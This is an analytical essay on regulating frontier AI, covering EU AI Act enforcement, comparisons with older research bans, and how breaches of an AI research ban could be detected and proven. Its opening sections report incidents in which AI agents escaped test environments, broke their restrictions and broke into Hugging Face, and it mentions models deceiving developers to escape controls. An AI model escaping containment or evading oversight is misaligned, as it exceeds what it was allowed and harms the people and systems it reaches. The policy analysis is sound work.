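In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the hacks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had sent formal requests after finding the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

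On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

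### The case that testing is exempt

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remarks to Euronews, including his view that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaping agent has entered service. The Act's text supports him well, since Article 2(8) exempts any testing before release. Putting a system into service also means supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI supplied an agent to break into Hugging Face.

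Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product reaches the market. He considers its application to unreleased models unsettled, and doesn't go as far as Scannell. There is also a fairness argument that a company at risk of losing 3% of its yearly sales should be able to rely on an exemption's ordinary meaning.

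However, if Scannell is right that the Act covers nothing before a model's release, it is hard to see why Article 55 mentions risks from development, or why developers must notify the Commission about a model they are still planning. Scannell's reading also fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well than the other model, because Arnold and Llerena's description implies that only the other model was unreleased. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI was not testing it before its release, and the exemption's wording would not apply.

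### The case that the Act applies

The Commission's strongest argument is that the duties fall on the provider of a released model and cover every version of it, so a company could not avoid them by testing a modified copy of a model it already sells. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but warn that similar future incidents may not be reportable. The next escape might involve only a newly pre-trained model that no customer has used.

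An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different argument, based on harm. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the July break-in would qualify. The advantage of this approach is that regulators can leave ordinary experiments alone.

The view that the Act began to apply only when the agents escaped also has a serious weakness. If the Act did not apply during the test, OpenAI had no duty under it to contain the agents, and the Commission could hardly fine the company for failing to do so. At most, the escape would create duties from then on, such as reporting and limiting the damage. According to Euronews, the Commission likens the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory, but that comparison supports earlier regulation, because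 biosafety rules cover the laboratory's locks and air filters while the virus is still inside.

According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That charge would be more useful because it concerns what the companies did before the harm. But it requires that companies have a duty to assess risk during research, so the Commission would also have to show that the obligations apply throughout a model's life.

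OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary agreement that helps developers comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable, according to Pistillo. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping those commitments. The companies' signatures would make it harder to argue that nobody expected precautions during testing, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope.

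### A model that nobody ever sells

Suppose an American company trains a model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never sells it. Engineers test it in a sealed environment for two months, then use it every day to help design the company's next model. In the sixth month, the first model gets onto the internet and damages a German firm's servers.

| Reading of the Act | Sealed tests | Daily use | Escape |
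|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release is exempt | Exempt | Exempt if it counts as development | Exempt |
| Duties follow a released model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Harm to the EU market brings the Act in | Not enforced | Not enforced | Enforceable |
| Internal deployment counts | Exempt | Covered if it takes place in the EU | Covered if staff in the EU already use it |

The reading based on a released model does not work here because there is no relevant released model. The company has other products, but this model comes from a separate pre-training run. The reading based on harm works only in the sixth month.

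Pistillo's analysis offers a way to reach the model earlier. He suggests that Article 2(8) covers only the work that precedes deployment of either kind, internal or external. The argument for applying the Act to daily use is as follows:

1. A developer puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
2. If the company's engineers in Dublin use the model through a coding tool, the company has put that tool into service.
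3. According to Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to it.

The third step is the weakest because it depends on a recital, and the article on the Act's scope mentions only *placing on the market* for general-purpose models. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, acknowledges that this wording could support excluding internal models. The argument also depends on where the engineers work. If the company moved them from Dublin to California to do the same work with the same model, the first step would no longer apply. Pistillo considers two other ways the Act could apply, when a company based in the EU uses a system and when a system's output is used in the EU, and regards the whole question as open.

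Under Recital 97, a model that its developer uses only for internal processes should generally be free of these duties if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. That is prudent advice, though the articles themselves give a court less basis for applying the Act to such models than the recital does.

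The Act probably covers development of a model that a company means to sell, but probably doesn't cover one that stays in a foreign laboratory, at least until it causes harm in Europe. Even if the Act applied, some of the AI Office's strongest remedies, such as restricting a model's availability or ordering its withdrawal or recall, would achieve little against a model that has no customers. Pandit also notes that a company can say it has shut the model down and is using a different one. He suggests that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problem, which would help with an unreleased model too.

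These gaps are a problem in a regulation, but they would defeat a ban, because a company could legally build a superintelligence as long as it never sold it. A company that wanted its AI to improve itself would have little need for customers. The exemption would also reward secrecy, because a developer that withheld a model because it was too dangerous would have fewer duties than one that released a harmless model.

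### Two laws without a release trigger

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These duties don't depend on a sale, so they could apply to the imaginary company if it trained its model with a little more than twice as much compute.

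SB 53 is weaker on incidents. It counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. Another provision covers models that deceive their developers to escape controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute whether each of those conditions was met. Arnold and Llerena conclude from the July incident that the United States needs better requirements for sharing information. Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties in SB 53 begin at deployment, whereas Illinois legislation expressly lists development as a trigger.

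The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) goes much further than the AI Act because its ban on precursor traits covers possession and internal use. Keeping the model in-house or in a sealed test would be no defence. The bill therefore avoids the gap in the AI Act and would let a prosecutor act before the model had done anything outside the laboratory.

But a ban on possession can make it a crime to find out whether a model is illegal. Suppose a company saves a copy of a model every night during training and tests it the next morning. On Wednesday the tests show that Tuesday's copy can automate AI research. The company has possessed a banned system since Tuesday night, and an outside evaluator who downloads the copy to check the result possesses one too. Recklessness is enough for guilt under the bill, so the company could be guilty if it had expected this ability to appear soon,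 and it would be legally safer not to test.

British drug law gives a defence to a person who takes an illegal drug from someone else to stop them committing an offence, provided the person then does all they reasonably can to destroy it or hand it over. Under a ban on AI possession, the safe harbour for developers who test, stop and report could work in the same way, as long as they kept the model sealed until officials decided what to do with it. Licensed evaluators would need a longer-lasting permission, limited to named models and secure facilities.

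A narrower exemption would depend on how people use the model, whereas Article 2(6) of the AI Act depends on why they built it, which is harder to prove and easier to misstate. The narrower exemption would not protect engineers who used their unreleased model to develop its successor, even if they sincerely called that work research.

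## What older bans on research show

Nobody has yet enforced a ban on AI research, so the best evidence about how one would work comes from other fields. Britain has limited experiments on human embryos since 1990. The United States and Britain have tried to outlaw drugs before chemists invent them. Almost every country has renounced chemical weapons, and the US government has argued for more than a decade about which pathogen experiments to fund. In all four fields, people eventually worked close to the limit, and lawmakers responded differently.

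### Embryos and the 14-day limit

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived in a laboratory, and the government later asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules for embryo research. The committee's 1984 report recommended limiting research to the first 14 days after fertilisation. It also recommended allowing research only under licence and making any unauthorised use of an embryo a crime, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*. An American government report had suggested the same limit in 1979, according to the Baker Institute (2022). The United States never made the limit law, but scientists still use it as a guide.

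The committee chose day 14 because the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form, appears at about that time. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so the streak can be seen as the start of a single individual. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 bans keeping an embryo after the streak appears, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 even if it has not. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* calls the prohibition about as fascinating as "a brick wall", because a lawyer can answer the client's only question with "No".

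For 26 years the limit restrained nobody, because human embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. Perfect compliance before 2016 is therefore weak evidence that the law could withstand pressure. The limit's main effect in those years was probably to protect the research it allowed. No statute covered embryo research before 1990, according to an essay collection from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. In 1985 MPs voted by a large majority for a bill that would have banned nearly all of it, but the bill ran out of time. Five years later Parliament accepted the research with a limit attached.

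Cloning later tested the Act's definition of an embryo. The 1990 text defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but cloning doesn't involve fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge agreed with an anti-abortion group that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency law that banned placing one in a womb. In 2003 the House of Lords decided that the Act had covered them all along. The judges reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because nobody knew of another way to make one.

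The second, harder test is stem cell-based embryo models, which are clusters of cells that organise themselves into something like an early embryo, without an egg or sperm. Lawyers generally think the Act does not cover them, though a court that followed the 2003 ruling might include a future model that could develop into a baby. Counting days would not work well for them anyway. In 2023 a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew a model that resembled a 14-day embryo after eight days.

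Scientists filled the gap with guidelines. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) recommended strict review for "integrated" models, which include the tissues that would support an embryo, such as the placenta, and lighter treatment for "non-integrated" models, which lack them. Newer experiments made that distinction hard to sustain, according to Progress Educational Trust's *ISSCR Embryo Models Working Group summary of findings and recommendations*. The society retired both terms in 2025, according to ISSCR's *Glossary*. The same update widened oversight and prohibited using the models for ectogenesis (growing a baby outside the body). Progress Educational Trust's *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis* describes this as consistent with a British code of practice that the trust helped to write. The code and the guidelines are voluntary,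 so a scientist who ignores them risks losing funding and publications but not imprisonment.

The 14-day limit on embryo research may soon change. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted in a June 2026 briefing that laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, and no longer because of technical limits. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, has recommended extending the limit to 28 days because research beyond day 14 could be valuable (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

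### Drugs that chemists redesign

American drug law starts from a list of banned substances. People can easily check what is on the list, but a chemist can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell a drug that is not on it. Underground laboratories in California did this in the early 1980s with variants of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, and officials could ban each variant only after it had reached users.

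Congress responded with the Analogue Act of 1986, which treats an unlisted substance as if it were listed when it meets three conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug. It must have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The seller must also intend people to consume it.

Chemists have no agreed way to measure similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), experts disagreed about whether a drug called AET resembled the listed ones, and a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to it. In a brief for *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, complained that federal appeals courts were still using several markedly different tests.

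Stephen McFadden, the defendant in that case, supplied a Virginia video shop with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine. The shop's owner bought them at $15 a gram and resold them for up to $70. According to the ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, his labels used wording from the Act. Some read "not for human consumption", and others stated that the powder contained none of a list of banned drugs or their analogues.

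The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that prosecutors must prove that a seller like McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can show either that he knew the law controlled it, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. Jurors may infer knowledge from concealment or evasive behaviour towards the police. The Court added that requiring knowledge eases concerns about vagueness, which is one reason the Analogue Act has survived with such a loose test.

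Chief Justice John Roberts objected to part of this. In his view, a person who knows only a substance's name may honestly not know that it is controlled. He set readers a "pop quiz": dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that people also take for fun, so which is controlled? (It is hydrocodone.)

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of substances based on their effect, rather than their similarity to drugs that are already banned. It covers any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and approved scientific research, and possession for personal use remains legal outside prisons. A chemist can't avoid the ban by changing a molecule's structure if the new molecule still has a psychoactive effect.

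People then argued over the Act's definition and exemptions. The government's drug advisers concluded that "poppers", inhaled chemicals that widen blood vessels, fell outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2017, trials over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because it is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters sold for recreation don't qualify for the medical exemption.

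The Act worked best on sellers who had shops. When the Home Office evaluated it in 2018, open sale in shops had largely ended, and the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used such drugs in the past year had fallen from 2.6% to 1.2% in the official crime survey. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabis was still causing serious harm among prisoners and homeless people.

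### Chemical weapons and the test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their intended use. It covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

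The convention has lists too, but they mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. A chemical that is on none of them is still a weapon if somebody plans to poison people with it. The drafters wanted this because of chemicals like chlorine, which purifies drinking water but which the German army also released at Ypres in 1915. Banning chlorine outright would be absurd, but if the ban covered only listed chemicals, leaving chlorine off the list would allow one of the oldest chemical weapons. The quantity test helps to distinguish the two uses, because water treatment doesn't require chlorine in artillery shells.

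Novichok nerve agents are the best-known attempt to get round the lists. Soviet chemists developed them from the 1970s, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who exposed the programme, said that one aim was to use ingredients that the coming treaty would not list. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Governments only added the agents to the lists in 2019, but the attack was still a clear breach because the criterion had always covered them.

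When a ban defines a weapon by its purpose, its exceptions can be exploited. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-type aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call that law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts. The convention's members decided only in December 2021, by a vote, that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with the exemption. A purpose-based definition is also very broad when a national legislature copies it into criminal law. American prosecutors used one to charge Carol Anne Bond with chemical weapons offences in a case where the only injury was a burnt thumb.

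Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last stockpiles declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention had been destroyed, a result few other bans can match. Syria, however, used chlorine and the nerve agent sarin after joining, even though the convention's general purpose criterion made those attacks illegal.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2012 two research groups described how they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread between ferrets through the air, and flu researchers suspended such work for a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for gain-of-function experiments with influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

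A dispute over what the pause covered began in 2016. EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit, was using a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to support work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May it reported that its Chinese partners had built hybrids of SARS-like bat viruses, and it proposed to test how well the hybrids infected cells and animals, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. NIH let the work continue, but EcoHealth had to stop and report the result if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

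EcoHealth's research on bat viruses came close to the limit, and a numerical benchmark for viral growth was meant to alert NIH. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found that NIH learned of growth above the benchmark only from a late progress report, which it did not follow up on until nearly two years after the due date. EcoHealth denies that the report was late or that the growth was enhanced, and the auditors did not judge the science. The bat viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. Even so, the benchmark could not have given timely warning, because NIH relied on EcoHealth to report and did not follow up when the report was overdue.

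By then the government had ended the pause, replacing it in December 2017 with case-by-case review of proposals expected to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". In an article summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz judged the principles reasonable but the review process too weak. NIH never referred the Wuhan work to the review panel, because it did not expect the experiments to produce such a pathogen. A letter from the Office of Senator Rick Scott cites reports that the panel only ever reviewed three grants.

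The policy that followed in 2024 was wider, but narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists had criticised, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The 2024 policy was due to start on 6 May 2025 but never took effect. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days.

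The order left NIH to decide which projects to stop in the meantime, and its staff tried to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, this assessment was inappropriate because the order required staff to submit every project that could fall under the definition. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, told them to send the full list. NIH (2025) also refused to consider requests for exceptions.

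The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis treatment, counted more than 40 awards suspended as a result, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. The order's definition includes making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, and NIH had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis projects under that heading. The group says most of the suspended studies were trying to identify the genes behind existing drug resistance, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

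*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July, more than ten months after its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, had told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The policy withholds federal money from research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes may continue if an independent panel finds that it falls outside the ban.

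The policy therefore has a prohibited class and a reviewed class just below it, much as the draft AI treaty does. The border between them is hard to locate. For example, a laboratory might want to learn which mutations help tuberculosis survive a new antibiotic. The work is reviewed if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" that it will make a strain resistant, and banned if the risk is "substantial", a word the policy doesn't define. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) calls the distinction "ambiguous as written". Under a passage on safety plans, such a plan is not a way to allow even the reviewed kind of research, which makes the border more confusing.

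Violators can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal falls in either class, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. Anyone whose project may have crossed into the banned class has to halt it and notify the government within 24 hours. The policy does not apply to purely computational work, including the design of new pathogens, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. It also doesn't prohibit privately funded experiments, since doing so would require an act of Congress.

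Reardon (2026) reports in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until the agency issues its own requirements, which were due in mid-November. Harvard Medical School's list of NIH notices, with entries up to 16 November, includes none that would end the pause.

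### How far AI resembles these cases

| Field | Physical trace | How fast the frontier moves | Who does the work | Commercial pressure | Harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryos | Embryos in a dish | Hardly at all until 2016 | A few licensed laboratories | Weak | Fertility research |
| Designer drugs | Powders and pills | New variants within months | Unknown chemists and dealers | Strong | Some become medicines |
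| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles and factories | Slowly | Mostly governments | Weak | Most of the chemical industry |
| Pathogens | Samples in secure laboratories | Fairly fast | Specialists who need grants | Weak | Vaccines and treatments |
| AI | Chips and electricity for large runs, little for algorithms | Very fast | A few companies for large runs, many researchers for algorithms | Very strong | Most present uses |

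The 14-day limit has kept its meaning because embryos develop at the same speed as they did in 1984, but a training run of 10^24 operations produces a more capable model every year. Supporters of a compute threshold can fairly cite the embryo rule as evidence that a clear number helps people comply, but the number in an AI law could not stay the same for decades. It would be easier to copy the way the Act pairs a number with a sign of development. An AI law could end a training run at a fixed amount of compute or at a worrying test score, whichever came first.

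Embryo models are a better guide to what would happen after a ban on AI research. Their makers reach a late stage of development by a route that the law did not measure, as AI developers do when they distil a large model into a small one. Voluntary guidelines have been a reasonable answer for embryo models because few laboratories can grow them and those laboratories depend on funders and journals. The same dependence let flu researchers suspend their own work in 2012. But a leading AI company pays for its own research, need not publish it, and expects to earn far more from its next model than anyone could from an embryo model.

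AI's commercial incentives are most like those of designer drugs. When the law banned a list of drugs, chemists kept making new ones that weren't on it, and AI developers might get around a list in the same way. The British evaluation is more encouraging for supporters of a ban, because it found that a blanket definition drove established businesses out of the trade. Companies that train the largest models resemble the shops more than the street dealers, since they have known addresses and a lot to lose. People who modify downloaded models at home are harder to reach, and a blanket AI law might leave them doing a larger share of AI development.

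An analogue clause would be less useful. Chemists can compare the fixed structures of two drugs, but a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities while sharing none of its weights. A court would therefore have to compare what the models do, which raises the same difficulties as a capability ban. The rule on guilt from McFadden's case would be more useful. It would require prosecutors to prove that a developer knew either that the law banned its model or that the model had the banned features. This would be much fairer than the recklessness standard in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), though developers would again benefit from avoiding testing.

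The test of purpose would work poorly for a ban on superintelligence. It works for chemicals because a nerve agent harms crowds only if somebody releases it, but the sponsors of the AI bills fear that well-meaning people will lose control of their systems. A company that wanted to cure cancer would pass the test even if it lost control of its model. The test would suit a ban on AI for designing weapons much better. The convention's use of lists does carry over to superintelligence. A legislature could define the forbidden system in general terms and use a compute threshold only to decide whom to inspect, so a forbidden system built with less compute would still be illegal even though it would not be inspected.

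Pathogen research resembles AI research most closely in having harmless uses, because the same experiment may help defeat a germ and strengthen it. People draw opposite lessons from its history. Senator Scott argues that a narrow definition and a trusting funder can miss a great deal, citing a panel that reviewed three grants and never saw the Wuhan project. The Treatment Action Group fears that a broad definition will end necessary research on the deadliest infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM argues for investing in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomes the first explicit prohibition as a milestone.

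Scott and the Treatment Action Group are both persuasive about the periods they describe. The 2017 rules depended on officials who rarely referred anything for review, and the 2025 order discouraged officials from using judgement at all. An AI ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence risks repeating the 2025 mistake, because a cautious official would have to list almost every capable model.

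The 2025 order also stopped research before the rules were written, as S. 5493 would by pausing advanced AI until its new department is ready. For pathogens, an existing agency with decades of experience was supposed to wait 120 days for a policy, and some projects were still on hold 18 months later. A new department starting with no staff would probably take longer. People who think advanced AI is about to become uncontrollable may welcome the delay, but Casar has presented the pause as temporary, and nothing in the published summaries would end it if the rules never came.

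## Finding and proving a breach

Most companies would probably obey a ban on AI research, but a government that thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone would also need to catch the few that don't. Its investigators would have to learn that a project exists, find out what it is doing, and prove in court that it violated the ban.

A government can know which companies to watch and still miss a breach, or find a breach and fail to prove it. In July 2026, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its own agents had broken their restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. An outside inspector with less access would probably have been slower. In early December, the European Commission was still assessing the company's answers. Even a government that knew everything about a model could lose a trial over whether the model "matches" human performance.

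### How the definition changes the evidence

Suppose an employee reports that a company is running 800 H100 chips in a rented warehouse. Agents with a warrant seize the chips, the company's records and a finished model. The government now knows that the project exists, but what else it must prove depends on how the law defines the offence.

Under a capability ban, the model itself is the main evidence, and experts can test it without knowing how the company made it. If the company deleted the model before the raid, the prosecution has little other evidence. A House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would help with this problem. It would require companies to preserve records for investigators, including model weights and telemetry (automatic logs of what a system did), according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber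 incident* (2026).

A precursor ban also depends on tests of the model, but one banned trait is enough. Because the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) covers possession, a prosecutor would not have to prove who trained the model, but would still need emails or internal forecasts to show that the company's managers knew of the risk. Under Ro Khanna's bill, the prosecutor would also need logs showing that the model had recursively improved itself.

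The model is less useful as evidence under a compute ban, because investigators can count its parameters but the file does not record how many tokens the company trained it on. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so a model with 50 billion parameters exceeds 10^24 FLOP only if its developer used more than about 3.3 trillion tokens. The prosecutor would therefore want training logs, data purchases and rental bills.

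Under a ban on a field of research, the crime could be an experiment that took an afternoon, so the model may be irrelevant. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so they often leave records. Notebooks and code are good evidence of what somebody tried, but weaker evidence that the work would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence.

| What the law forbids | Most useful evidence | Hardest point to prove |
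|---|---|---|
| A capability | The model and its test results | That the results amount to human-level performance |
| A precursor trait | The model, its tests and internal forecasts | That the trait "could lead to" superintelligence |
| Training compute | Chip logs, bills and data records | Which computations belong to the same model |
| A field of research | Code, notebooks and messages | How much the work would advance AI |

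The draft treaty would make proof easier by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. An American criminal law could not safely copy this presumption. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the trial judge told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the murder conviction because the jurors might have thought that the defendant had to disprove intent. Congress could instead make the oversized training run itself the crime, so prosecutors would not have to prove its purpose.

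### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. Established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are highly skilled but generally law-abiding, and inspectors know where to find them. Academics and others with few resources might continue the research for ideological reasons, but they would probably progress slowly unless they found a completely new approach.

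Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight would help to find covert projects, 12 would monitor organisations that have declared themselves, and five would check what known chips are doing. The other three would stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. He acknowledges that five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

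Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best for finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, anonymous channels, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. S. 5493 may not provide money for such rewards, because the summary by Sanders and Casar mentions prison and the end of the company but no fines. A fine of $20 million a day would produce $200 million in ten days, and a whistleblower on the SEC's terms would get $20 million to $60 million of that.

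Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87% for a staff of 200 but less than 10% for a staff of ten. A secret government project would choose loyal people, which would lower the odds. The leading companies already employ some people who might come forward, since several of their employees publicly endorsed S. 5493, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to Cappelletti. But as AI takes over more of the research, projects will need fewer people, and the chance of a report will fall.

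For declared organisations, Scher suggests full-time auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI laboratory would have too much code to read, so Scher also suggests having an AI review it and report only findings relevant to the ban, such as a new training method. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the AI reviewed all the code and that nobody could trick it into missing something.

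Laboratories could also register their research plans before starting. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental breaches, but it would also help prosecutors, because running an unregistered experiment would be a clear violation whatever the experiment was about. If a laboratory described a banned experiment honestly and officials approved it, the officials would be at fault.

American law would allow much of this, with conditions. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, but a judge can issue one under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a particular violation. Researchers could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, unless the government gave them immunity. Companies have no such right, so their records would probably be more useful than interviews.

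For known chips, inspectors could review the code for every large training run and look for unfamiliar methods. Anyone who developed a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster would reveal it by using it on a large monitored one. To stop capable models from spreading, an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data, so that the model would be poor at AI research. But Scher notes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

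Whistleblower channels and interviews would be straightforward to set up, but checking how chips are used needs a lot more research before governments could use it. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most of the research, because a hidden project would then need chips but hardly any experts. Overall, he is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban.

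### The limit on unmonitored chips

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters is meant to restrict what a hidden project could do. Scher and colleagues work out how long a training run would take by dividing its compute by the speed the chips actually reach. They assume that the chips run at half speed and use 8-bit numbers, a less precise format in which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen chips then reach the treaty's monitoring threshold in about a week:

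10^22 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Reaching the ban at 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or about two years. With the more precise 16-bit numbers, both times double. The limit therefore allows hobbyists to train small models without supervision, but makes it impractical to break the ban with unmonitored chips.

Governments would have to give the treaty's technical body a register of these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. These rules would simplify the investigator's job, because an undeclared cluster above the limit is a breach whatever its owner uses it for. The 800 chips in the warehouse would prove a violation even if the company had used them only to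 forecast the weather.

Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. The table below shows Scher and colleagues' judgements of how hard each cluster would be to find, and how long each would take to reach 10^24 FLOP on their assumptions.

| H100s in the cluster | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | About 28 hours |
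| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | About 4 months |
| 16 | Difficult | About 2 years |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because inspectors might miss them and they are fast enough to break the ban within months. At 2025 prices, 500 H100s cost about $16 million, which any government and many companies could afford. A 16-chip limit makes it illegal to hide such a cluster, but finding it would still depend on sales records, informants and luck.

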